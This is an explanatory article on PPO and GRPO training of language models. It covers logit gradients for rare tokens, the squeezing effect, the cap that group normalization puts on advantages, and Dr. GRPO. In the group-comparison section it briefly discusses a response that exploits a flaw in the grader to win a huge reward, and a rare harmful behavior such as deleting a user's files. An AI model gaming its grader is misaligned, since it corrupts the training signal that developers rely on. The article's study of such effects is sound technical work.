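# How PPO and GRPO update low-probability tokens: clipping, KL penalties and advantage normalization

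## The training loop and the two objectives

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are reinforcement learning algorithms used to train language models that have already learned to predict text. The model writes responses, a grader scores them, and the algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI researchers published PPO in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the usual choice for training chat models on human preferences. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO in 2024 as a variant of PPO that needs fewer computing resources. Many developers now use it for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

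PPO and GRPO both train a model on its own outputs, which makes rare outputs a special case. A model may pick a certain word once in a hundred tries, or answer in a certain style once in a thousand responses. Training can make such an output common, barely change how often it appears, or eliminate it, depending on the details of the update.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each token it computes a score, the logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, which in modern models has more than 100,000 entries. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

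π(v | s) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The context s is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The model then samples the next token from these probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy π_θ with weights θ, and each token is an action.

Suppose a model has just finished a line of algebra and gives probability 0.9 to "So" and 0.01 to "Wait" as the next token. The logits of the two tokens differ by ln(90), or about 4.5. The probabilities come from *DAPO* (2025), a GRPO-based training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The words are invented, though *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that one model suddenly began to use "wait" much more often partway through training, as it reconsidered its own steps.

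"Wait" is a rare token in this context, though it may be common in others. It is also a forking token, because a response that contains it is likely to go back and check the algebra instead of carrying on as usual. Checking the algebra is a rare behavior, meaning a kind of response, possibly hundreds of tokens long, that the model gives in a small fraction of samples.

Lopsided positions like this one are normal. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, found that only a few candidates at each step hold any probability worth mentioning. The standard measure of the spread is entropy:

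H(s) = −Σ_v π(v | s) ln π(v | s)

If a third token has all of the remaining 0.09 probability in the example, the entropy is about 0.36. A uniform choice among 100,000 tokens would have an entropy of 11.5, and a model that always picked the same token would have an entropy of zero. Researchers usually report the average over all positions in a batch of responses, and they call it entropy collapse when that average falls to near zero during training.

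### One rollout step

A response that the model samples for training is a rollout. One rollout step of PPO or GRPO goes like this:

1. The model samples responses to a batch of prompts.
2. A grader gives each response a reward. The grader can be a reward model (a second network trained to predict human preferences) or a program that compares the final answer with the right one.
3. The algorithm converts rewards into advantages. An advantage is a number for how much better or worse than expected a response, or a single token in it, turned out. Its sign decides whether training raises or lowers the token.
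4. The optimizer makes one or more gradient updates to the weights. Then the model samples a fresh batch.

The number of updates in the last step varies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives one to four per batch as common practice. The DAPO team sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts in every rollout step, then made sixteen updates, each on 512 of the 8,192 responses. DeepSeek used the same totals for R1. In the original GRPO experiments, described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question and made one update after each round of sampling.

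Reusing a batch saves computation, but by the sixteenth update the model being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the responses. Most components of the two objectives exist because of this difference.

### Current, old and reference policies

The formulas use three versions of the model. The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first R1 model, illustrates how often each one changes.

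| Policy | What it does | When it changes | Interval in the R1-Zero run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy, π_θ | Receives the updates | At every gradient update | 1 update |
| Old policy, π_old | Wrote the current batch of responses | At every new batch | 16 updates |
| Reference policy, π_ref | Serves as the anchor of the KL penalty | Seldom or never | 400 updates, or 25 rollout steps |

Readers tend to confuse the old policy with the reference policy, and some papers add to the confusion. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, use "reference policy" for the model that generated the responses, which is the old policy. The 2017 PPO paper includes a variant with a KL penalty, which also measures distance from the old policy. In language-model training, the reference policy is normally a frozen copy of the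 model from before reinforcement learning began. That copy can be replaced during training, as in the R1-Zero run, and the DAPO team used no reference policy.

The distinction matters for rare tokens because their distance from the old policy resets to zero with every new batch, while their distance from the reference policy can keep growing as long as the reference is fixed.

The distance from the old policy enters the objectives as the probability ratio:

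ρ_t = π_θ(o_t | s_t) / π_old(o_t | s_t)

Here o_t is the token sampled at position t and s_t is its context. (Many papers write r for both this ratio and the reward.) If "Wait" had probability 0.01 when the model sampled it and has 0.011 after a few updates, its ratio is 1.1. At the first update on a batch, the current and old policies are the same model, so in theory every ratio is 1. In practice the ratios can differ from 1 even then, because developers often generate responses with one piece of software and train with another. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) notes that differences between the two add to the mismatch between the old and current policies.

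### The PPO objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, started from a known problem. Making several updates on the same batch with the plain policy gradient often changed the policy destructively. Their remedy was to maximize a clipped objective, which for a language model reads:

J_PPO(θ) = E { (1/|o|) Σ_t min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ) }

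E is the average over prompts q and responses o sampled from the old policy. The sum runs over the response's |o| tokens, and A_t is the advantage of token t. The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise returns the nearer limit; ε is often 0.2. Because the objective takes the smaller of the two products, a token stops contributing a gradient once its ratio rises above 1 + ε if its advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if its advantage is negative.

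To get A_t, PPO trains a value model alongside the policy. The value model, V, looks at a context and predicts how much reward is still to come. Generalized advantage estimation, the usual method, compares each prediction with the next:

δ_t = R_t + γV(s_t+1) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_t+1 + (γλ)²δ_t+2 + …

R_t is the reward at token t, which is zero at most positions because graders usually score only the finished response. The discount γ is normally 1 for language models, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later values of δ get. If the value model predicts 0.4 before "Wait" and 0.6 after it, then δ at that token is 0.2, which counts toward the credit for "Wait" regardless of the rest of the response.

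The full 2017 PPO objective has two more terms. One subtracts the value model's squared prediction error, which is needed when the value model and the policy share weights. The other adds an entropy bonus that rewards spread-out probabilities. Language-model developers later changed the reward to penalize responses that drift from what the reference model would have written. They subtract β ln(π_θ / π_ref) from the reward at each token, where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

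### The GRPO objective

The value model is expensive. It is typically another network about as large as the policy, and it has to learn accurate predictions for every token from a reward that arrives only at the end. DeepSeek's researchers removed it. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of G responses and uses the group's average reward as the expectation against which to judge each one:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

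J_GRPO(θ) = E { (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t ( min( ρ_i,t A_i , clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ) }

The index i runs over the responses in the group, R_i is the reward of response i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The clipped term is the same as in PPO. GRPO puts the KL penalty, D_KL, in the objective instead of the reward. Its coefficient β was 0.04 in the DeepSeekMath experiments and 0.001 for R1-Zero.

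With one reward per response, GRPO gives every token in response i the same advantage, A_i. The advantage of a token such as "Wait" therefore depends on the whole answer, including any arithmetic error 300 tokens later. PPO can in principle assign credit to individual tokens more accurately, if its value model is good enough.

PPO and GRPO both remain in use. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) presents them as the standard examples of training with and without a value model. The formulas vary in their details. For V3.2, DeepSeek kept GRPO but defined the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

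### Direct and indirect updates

Both objectives sum only over tokens that the old policy sampled. If no rollout contains "Wait" at that position, neither objective has a term with its probability ratio or advantage, so "Wait" gets no direct update, however much reward it would have earned. The KL penalty doesn't change this, because the usual implementations also evaluate it only at the sampled token. An entropy bonus does directly affect unsampled tokens, because entropy depends on the whole vocabulary, but it pushes the distribution to be more even regardless of whether "Wait" would have earned reward.

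At probability 0.01, "Wait" can go a long time without being sampled. If all 16 responses in a group passed through exactly this context, the chance that at least one would contain "Wait" there is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. For a group of 64 it is 47%. But responses to the same prompt soon diverge, and deep inside a response the model may visit a given context only once, which leaves a 1% chance of sampling "Wait" there. The token at 0.9 gets a direct update nearly every time.

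An unsampled token's probability still changes, partly because the probabilities are normalized to sum to 1. Suppose an update raises only the logit of "So", by 0.1. "So" goes from 0.9 to about 0.909, and "Wait" falls from 0.01 to about 0.0091, losing 9% of its probability even though it wasn't sampled. A real update also shifts the logits of unsampled tokens slightly. When training lowers the probability of a sampled token other than "So", most of the freed probability goes to "So". Peng and colleagues show that the most likely token receives the largest increase whenever the penalized token is a different one.

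*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) examines how normalization affects correct actions that are not sampled. In a simulation, a softmax policy over 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct, was trained with group-relative updates. The success rate, meaning the total probability of correct actions, rose at every group size. At intermediate group sizes, however, that probability concentrated on a subset of the correct actions, and the others became less likely.

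That simulation uses a single list of actions, so it leaves out the other route, shared parameters. A language model computes its logits as z = Wh, where the vector h summarizes the context and the matrix W is the same in every context. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives the gradient on W as the gradient on the logits multiplied by h. An update made in one context therefore shifts the logits in another in proportion to the dot product of their h vectors. The earlier layers are also shared, and *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) gives the general form of this coupling between positions. If "Wait" earns reward after an incorrect line of algebra in one problem, its probability may rise after similar lines in other problems, even where no rollout has tried it. Its probability can also fall this way, so this route, unlike normalization,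 has no fixed direction. The formulas alone don't determine how strong the effect is in a given model.

Once a rollout contains "Wait", four parts of the update determine how much its probability changes. The raw gradient determines how a single sampled token changes the logits, and the advantage scales that gradient and sets its sign. The clip on the probability ratio can set the gradient to zero partway through a rollout step, and the KL penalty moves the token's probability back toward its value under the reference policy.

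## The gradient from one sampled token

Without the clip and the KL penalty, each sampled token adds its probability ratio times its advantage to the PPO or GRPO objective. The effect of a gradient step on this term is easy to work out by hand in the tabular case, where the optimizer can move every logit separately. Real language models aren't tabular, but the result explains much of what happens to rare tokens.

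### The update to the logits

At the first update on a batch the ratio is 1, so the gradient of ρA is the same as the gradient of A ln π(a), where a is the sampled token. From the softmax formula:

ln π(a) = z_a − ln Σ_u exp(z_u)

Raising z_a slightly raises the first term by the same amount and the second by π_a times that amount. Raising any other logit z_b changes only the second term, by π_b times the amount. A gradient step of size η therefore gives:

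Δz_a = ηA(1 − π_a)

Δz_b = −ηAπ_b, for every other token b

*STARE* (2026) derives the logit update for GRPO in the same way, with the clip inactive. *HTPO* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the probability ratio multiplies the gradient at later updates on the same batch. When a token's ratio has reached 1.1, this makes its gradient 10% larger.

Sampling "Wait", which has probability 0.01, moves its logit by 0.99ηA, while sampling "So", which has probability 0.9, moves its logit by 0.1ηA. A formula in *GAW-PO* (2026) implies that the absolute changes over the whole vocabulary add up to 2η|A|(1 − π_a), so one occurrence of "Wait" moves the logits about ten times as much in total as one occurrence of "So".

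But "So" occurs ninety times as often. Averaged over everything the model might sample at this position, the change in a token's logit is:

E[Δz_v] = ηπ_v(A_v − Ā)

A_v is the advantage when v is chosen, and Ā is the average advantage, weighted by probability. If "Wait" has an advantage of 1 and the other tokens have 0, its logit rises by 0.0099η per visit on average. It rises by 0.99η about once in a hundred visits, when "Wait" is sampled, and doesn't change on the others. A token with probability 0.5 and the same advantage would gain 0.25η per visit on average, about 25 times as much.

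### Three tokens

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. To get from logits to log-probabilities, subtract the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes:

Δ ln π_v ≈ Δz_v − Σ_u π_u Δz_u

Writing S for the sum of the squared probabilities, this comes to:

Δ ln π_a ≈ ηA(1 − 2π_a + S)

Δ ln π_b ≈ ηA(S − π_a − π_b)

In the running example, "So" has probability 0.9, "Wait" has 0.01, and a third token, "Then", has the remaining 0.09, so S is about 0.818. The table shows how much each token's log-probability changes, in units of η|A|, when the model samples one of the three and training penalizes it.

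| Sampled and penalized | "So" (0.9) | "Then" (0.09) | "Wait" (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | −0.02 | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| "Then" | +0.17 | −1.64 | −0.72 |
| "Wait" | +0.09 | −0.72 | −1.80 |

A reward reverses every sign.

In the bottom row, "Then" loses a good deal of probability although the model never sampled it. Its logit rises by 0.09η|A|, but the logit of "So" rises ten times as much, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Nearly 80% of the probability that "So" gains comes from "Then", because "Wait", the penalized token, had little probability to begin with.

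With η|A| = 0.1, a large step chosen to make the changes visible, penalizing "Wait" lowers its probability from 0.0100 to 0.0084. "Then" also falls, from 0.090 to 0.084, while "So" rises from 0.900 to 0.908. Entropy at the position falls from 0.358 to 0.335. A reward of the same size raises "Wait" to 0.0120 and entropy to 0.381. It also raises "Then" to 0.097, although "Then" was not the sampled token.

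### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) named this pattern the squeezing effect and used it to explain a puzzle in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses without sampling new ones. During DPO, the rejected responses become less likely, as intended, but the preferred responses often do too. In the paper's experiments, so did every other kind of response tracked. The lost probability went to the outputs that were already most likely. For example, the log-likelihood of the response made up of the top token at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs.

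For a softmax classifier with a trainable last layer, a penalty provably always lowers the probability of the penalized class and raises that of the most likely remaining class. What happens to the other classes depends on the starting distribution. In a toy problem with 50 classes, when the starting distribution was flat, the lost probability spread evenly over the other classes. When the distribution was peaked and the penalty was applied to the top class, the lost probability went to the other likely classes. When the penalty was applied to a class with a probability of roughly 0.00001, the top class rose sharply and everything else fell, including three classes that had been fairly likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces these cases and attributes the effect to softmax normalization, since the test contains no neural network.

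An experiment by Ren and Sutherland supports this explanation. They first trained a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began, and squeezing weakened. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained with the ordinary pipeline in 69% of comparisons, and Claude preferred them in 60%.

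It is less clear how much of this carries over to PPO and GRPO. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a "rich-get-richer" dynamic, in which penalizing a token raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It concludes that negative feedback speeds up an irreversible collapse into low entropy. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) starts from much the same gradient but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that penalties move probability to other plausible tokens. In its experiments, negative updates raised both average accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

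Negative feedback can spread probability out or concentrate it, depending on which tokens receive it. After a penalty on token a, another token b gains probability only if π_a + π_b is greater than S. S never exceeds the largest probability in the distribution, so a penalty on the most probable token raises all the others, as in the top row of the table. A penalty on "Wait" raises only tokens with probability above about 0.81.

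A DPO dataset can contain a rejected token that the model would write once in 100,000 tries, and training penalizes it on every pass. Under PPO or GRPO, the model would have to sample that token first, so most penalties fall on common tokens. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one reason training on a model's own samples works better. If all three tokens in the example carried an equal penalty, the expected change at the position would be zero. On average, squeezing occurs only when rare tokens do worse than common ones, which may often be the case because a token is usually common because it is a good choice.

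Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing does limit exploration under GRPO. They measured Pass@128, the share of questions a model gets right at least once in 128 attempts. After GRPO on 3,000 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored lower than before on four of five olympiad-level benchmarks, with one score falling from 40% to 23%. The 7B model improved on all five. Some of these differences are small, since a single question is worth 3.3 points, and if squeezing limited exploration in general, we would expect both models to get worse.

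Their more direct test tracks the average log-probability of the responses a model gives when it always picks the top token. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, GRPO raised it from −124.3 to −122.4, which fits squeezing. Rewarding common tokens would have the same effect, though, so the test can't isolate the role of penalties. (The corresponding 2025 figures are identical to seven decimal places for three different training methods, probably a copying error.)

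*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the earlier analysis to GRPO and uses influence scores to identify tokens in penalized responses that it would be better not to penalize. Other methods, including the one in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2026), use token probability to choose some rare tokens to protect from penalties.

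### Rare tokens in a full batch

In the tabular case, a rewarded token always becomes more likely, because 1 − 2π_a + S is never negative. In a real network, the token's probability fails to rise surprisingly often. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo et al., 2025) traced this failure to the factor 1 − π.

They first followed the gradient from the logits back through the network. For a single token, they bound the size of the gradient δ at any layer as follows:

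C_low |A| (1 − π) ≤ ‖δ‖ ≤ C_high |A| (1 − π)

The constants are products, over all the layers in between, of the least and the most that each layer can stretch a vector. (The exact formula has a weight that also includes the probability ratio and the KL penalty, but it is usually close to A.)

These bounds are a weak guarantee, because if the two stretch factors differ by a factor of two at every layer, the bounds are a billion times apart after 30 layers. The lower bound has a further problem at the output, where the gradient passes from more than 100,000 logits to a few thousand activations, so some nonzero gradients must cancel to zero. Measurements by Yang and colleagues are more convincing. During GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and the rest always tell the truth, they sorted the sampled tokens into four probability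 ranges: below 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and above 0.75. The gradient norm over all the model's parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − π.

Next they updated the model on tokens from one probability range at a time. Using only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25 produced nearly the same pattern of probability changes as using all of them, while using only the tokens above 0.75 produced a very different one. The probabilities of the tokens above 0.75 even changed more when the update used only the low-probability tokens than when it used only the tokens above 0.75.

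The more probable a rewarded token was, the less likely a full update was to raise its probability. Among rewarded tokens with a probability above 0.75, slightly under half became more probable. A rewarded token at 0.95 contributes only a small gradient, which the gradients from less probable tokens elsewhere in the batch can easily outweigh.

Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. One, Advantage Reweighting, multiplies each token's advantage by απ + (1 − α). With α = 0.3, their setting for the puzzles, "Wait" keeps 70% of its advantage and "So" keeps 97%. The push on the sampled token's own logit is then about seven times as large for "Wait" as for "So", a modest reduction from ten times.

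The other remedy, Low-Probability Token Isolation (Lopti), first updates the model on tokens with probability at or below 0.5, then on the rest. If the first pass wrongly lowers the probability of a rewarded token in the second group, that token's 1 − π grows, so the second pass updates it more strongly. Updating the high-probability tokens first gave results well below plain GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth epoch. Lopti also lengthens each training step by 40 to 45%, because it goes through the batch twice.

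On the puzzles, Advantage Reweighting improved the accuracy of a GRPO-trained 3B model by 35.9% relative to plain GRPO, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. The paper also tests REINFORCE++, which normalizes advantages over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group. The table shows average accuracy for those runs and for GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Training run | Baseline | Advantage Reweighting | Lopti | Both |
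|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, 3B model, REINFORCE++ | 23% | 34% | 29% | 41% |
| Puzzles, 7B model, REINFORCE++ | 56% | 67% | 72% | 79% |
| Mathematics (DSR-Uniform), 7B model, GRPO | 39.0% | 40.0% | 39.6% | no further gain |
| Mathematics (ORZ), 7B model, GRPO | 39.8% | 41.1% | 40.7% | no further gain |

The gains on mathematics are around one point, and all the runs used the same random seed. On the puzzles, values of α outside 0.2 to 0.3 could do worse than plain GRPO.

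*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, by contrast, gives low-probability tokens more weight instead of less, and reports consistent gains over DAPO across several models and benchmarks. So the measurements show that low-probability tokens dominate the update, but not that this is generally harmful. "Low-probability" is also a broad category here, since the lowest range runs up to 0.25. At any given position, the model samples a token with probability 0.2 twenty times as often as one with probability 0.01. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about tokens as rare as "Wait".

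### Shared weights and Adam

The tabular derivation leaves out the weights that all contexts share. Ren and Sutherland give the more general formula. To first order, the change in log-probabilities in context s′ after an update in context s is a product of three factors:

Δ ln π(· | s′) ≈ η · N(s′) · K(s′, s) · g(s)

Here g(s) is the push on the logits from the tabular case, which is A(1 − π_a) for the sampled token a and −Aπ_b for every other token b. N(s′) is the softmax normalization, which subtracts the weighted average. K(s′, s), the neural tangent kernel, measures how far a push on each logit in s moves each logit in s′. In the tabular case, K is the identity matrix when s and s′ are the same context and zero otherwise.

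If only the last layer is trainable, K within a single context is the identity times ‖h‖², the squared length of the context vector h. The derivation then holds exactly, with a step size of η‖h‖². It is no longer exact if earlier layers are also trained, because a penalty on "Wait" then changes h too. This tends to lower the logits of other tokens whose output weights resemble those of "Wait", perhaps "Hmm" or "wait" without the capital. An update in one context can also strongly affect predictions in another. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on preferred responses, ChatGPT's rewordings of those responses also became more likely at first, though they were never in the training data.

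A plain gradient step is proportional to the gradient, but most language-model training uses Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every gradient became ten times larger, the steps would soon be the same size as before. The factor 1 − π therefore no longer determines how far the weights move, but it still determines how much each token counts relative to the others in its batch, because the gradients are added up before Adam rescales them.

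This can favor rare events. Suppose the gradient on some weight has been close to zero for a long time, and then one batch containing "Wait" produces a much larger one. With Adam's usual decay rates (0.9 for the average of the gradient and 0.999 for the average of its square), the weight moves by about three times the learning rate, almost regardless of the new gradient's size. The running average of the gradient then keeps moving the weight in the same direction for several more updates. Weights that regularly receive large gradients don't get this boost.

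Yang and colleagues measured probability changes using plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, whereas their training runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, at 0.000001. The share of rewarded common tokens whose probability rises in an actual run could therefore be higher or lower than they measured.

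## How group comparison scores an outlier response

Under GRPO, giving a rare behavior such as deleting a user's files an enormous negative reward does little to eliminate it. The update to a sampled token is proportional to its advantage, which GRPO calculates by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. An extreme reward also increases that standard deviation, which limits the size of the advantage.

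### The cap of √(G − 1)

Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and d_i = R_i − μ for the deviation of response i, so that GRPO's advantage is A_i = d_i/σ. The deviations sum to zero, so if response 1 is the outlier, the other G − 1 deviations add up to −d_1. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at −d_1/(G − 1) each. Therefore:

Gσ² = Σ_i d_i² ≥ d_1² + d_1²/(G − 1) = d_1² · G/(G − 1)

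|A_1| = |d_1| / σ ≤ √(G − 1)

In a group of G responses, the normalized advantage can be at most √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of 8, 3.87 for a group of 16 and 7.94 for a group of 64. A response reaches this cap exactly when all the others have the same lower reward. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze a group in *STAR-GRPO* where one response has a positive reward M and the rest have zero. The outlier's advantage is √(G − 1) and each of the others has an advantage of −1/√(G − 1), whatever M is.

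Some software and the derivations in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by G − 1 instead of G. This gives a slightly larger value, so the cap falls to (G − 1)/√G, or 2.47 for a group of 8 and 3.75 for a group of 16. Other figures here use G unless stated otherwise.

### A penalty of −100

In this example, a group contains eight responses to an algebra problem. Three are right and get a reward of 1, four are wrong and get 0, and the eighth does something the developer wants to prevent. The table shows how the advantages change with the eighth response's reward.

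| Reward of the eighth response | Right answers | Wrong answers | Eighth response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| −1 | 1.13 | −0.38 | −1.89 |
| −10 | 0.54 | 0.25 | −2.62 |
| −100 | 0.40 | 0.37 | −2.65 |
| −1,000 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Lowering the eighth response's reward from −1 to −100 strengthens the push against it by only 40%, but it also nearly erases the difference in advantage between right and wrong answers in the rest of the group. The mean drops to −12.1 and the standard deviation rises to 33.2, so that difference is 0.03, compared with 2.07 when the eighth response is merely wrong. The four wrong answers now have positive advantages, so training raises their probabilities almost as strongly as those of the right answers, and the model learns almost nothing about algebra from this prompt.

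A moderate penalty works better. With a penalty of −2, the eighth response would get an advantage of −2.29, which is 87% of the cap, and the advantages of right and wrong answers would still differ by 1.08.

A response that exploits a flaw in the grader and gets a huge reward also distorts the advantages of the other responses in its group, because its reward shifts the mean and standard deviation used to score them. Tian and colleagues point out that reducing the suspicious response's advantage afterwards doesn't correct the others. Their method scores every response in two ways and gives a response less weight in the group statistics when its two scores disagree. In a medical reasoning experiment, this raised an independent judge's score from 0.27 to 0.32.

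The division also magnifies tiny differences. If seven responses score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, the last gets the full advantage of 2.65. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports this problem in models trained to recommend items. The reward was the share of people who had named a recommended item. When only one list in a group contained an item that anyone had named, that list got the same advantage whether 1 person in 40 had named the item or all 40 had. One such run diverged after about 850 steps. Another run, with a control on response length, trained normally, so the divergence is a worst case.

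### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It leaves out the standard deviation, so the advantage is A_i = R_i − μ. It also removes the objective's 1/|o_i| factor, under which each token of a long response counts for less than each token of a short one.

In the group with the −100 penalty, Dr. GRPO's advantages are 13.1 for right answers, 12.1 for wrong ones and −87.9 for the outlier. The difference between right and wrong is 1 again, as in any other group, and nothing caps the penalty. But σ is a single number for the whole group, so leaving it out multiplies all eight advantages by 33 without changing their proportions, and wrong answers still get nearly the same push as right ones. Leaving out σ also gives this group more weight relative to the others in the batch. Adam rescales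 only the combined gradient, so one group with advantages this large could dominate an entire update.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the effect is reversed, because σ is at most 0.5 and dividing by it always enlarges the advantage. If one response out of 16 is correct, its advantage is 0.94 under Dr. GRPO and 3.87 under GRPO, about 4.1 times as much. If eight of the 16 are correct, the division only doubles the advantages. GRPO therefore gives more weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right, which Liu and colleagues call a question-level difficulty bias.

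Their experiments don't show how much this bias matters, because Dr. GRPO removes the length factor and the division by the standard deviation together. A 1.5B model trained on mathematics problems wrote much shorter wrong answers with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, which they attribute to removing the length factor. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) tested the standard deviation separately. Removing it raised an 8B model's average score for expressing its uncertainty faithfully by 0.06, but this was one model on an unusual task. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how strongly a given β weights the KL penalty relative to the reward.

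### Very easy and very hard prompts

For rewards of 0 and 1, the effect of the division has an exact form. If k of the G responses are correct, then σ = √(k(G − k))/G, and the advantages are:

A = √((G − k)/k) for a correct response

A = −√(k/(G − k)) for an incorrect response

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) gives these formulas and notes that multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change the normalized advantages. Adding a constant doesn't change them either, so they are the same whether wrong answers score −1, as in *DAPO*, or 0.

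Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, add up the updates from a whole group. Let s₊ be the gradient of a response's log-probability, averaged over the correct responses, and s₋ the same average over the incorrect ones. At the first update on a batch, without the KL penalty, the group contributes:

g = (1/G) [ k √((G − k)/k) s₊ − (G − k) √(k/(G − k)) s₋ ] = σ (s₊ − s₋)

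By the group-standard-deviation identity, the direction of the GRPO update is the contrast between correct and incorrect responses, and its strength is σ, the same standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the strength is σ². For the same contrast, an evenly split group therefore produces the strongest update under either method. With G = 16, a group with one success produces an update 48% as strong as an evenly split group's under GRPO, and 23% as strong under Dr. GRPO. Dividing by σ thus narrows the gap for prompts with very high or very low success rates, but their updates are still weaker.

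In very large groups, σ approaches √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability of success on the prompt. The gradient of p itself is p(1 − p)(s₊ − s₋). GRPO's update is therefore the gradient of p divided by √(p(1 − p)), and that is the gradient of a different function:

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇ 2 arcsin(√p)

Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate, while GRPO maximizes its arcsine transform, which statisticians use to even out the variance of proportions. The transform gives a small improvement in the success rate p a weight of 2 at p = 0.5, 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95, and 31.6 at p = 0.001.

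In groups of 16 responses, dividing by the standard deviation σ boosts a success with probability 0.001 about twice as much as one with probability 0.5. The formula gives a ratio of 16, but it assumes groups large enough to contain many successes. The smallest nonzero σ in a group of 16 is √15/16, so the division can't enlarge any advantage by more than a factor of 4.1. Averaged over all the groups the model might sample, it multiplies the update by about 4.1 at p = 0.001 and about 2.1 at p = 0.5.

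The difference between theory and practice also appears in Bay and Yearick's figures for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates measured for an 8B model. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% receive 24.7% of the total gradient under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of 8, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

The same simulation suggests that the extra weight can help. GRPO raised the average success rate on the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO reached 0.88 in the same number of steps. Some of that difference may come from larger steps, since dividing by σ at least doubles every advantage. Each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so learning could not transfer between prompts.

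### Groups with no contrast

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every deviation is zero and so is every advantage. (Software adds a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) With rewards of 0 and 1, the probability of this is:

P(no contrast) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model shows a behavior in one response out of a thousand (p = 0.001), 98.4% of groups of 16 responses (G = 16) contain no instance of it. With G = 64, the figure is still 93.8%. Other things may also affect the reward, so a group without the behavior can have plenty of contrast between right and wrong answers, but it gives no signal about the behavior itself, so the number of samples matters a lot for rare behaviors.

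Groups without contrast are also common in ordinary training. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, 44% of groups would have no contrast at G = 8, 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. About 11% of the problems were solved in either all or none of the 64 recorded attempts.

A model can sometimes solve a problem that earned it no reward in training. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, trained a 0.5B model five times on 1,023 mathematics problems, with groups of 8 responses. Of 218 hard problems that had earned no reward in at least one run, the model solved 116 at least once in a later test with 128 attempts per problem.

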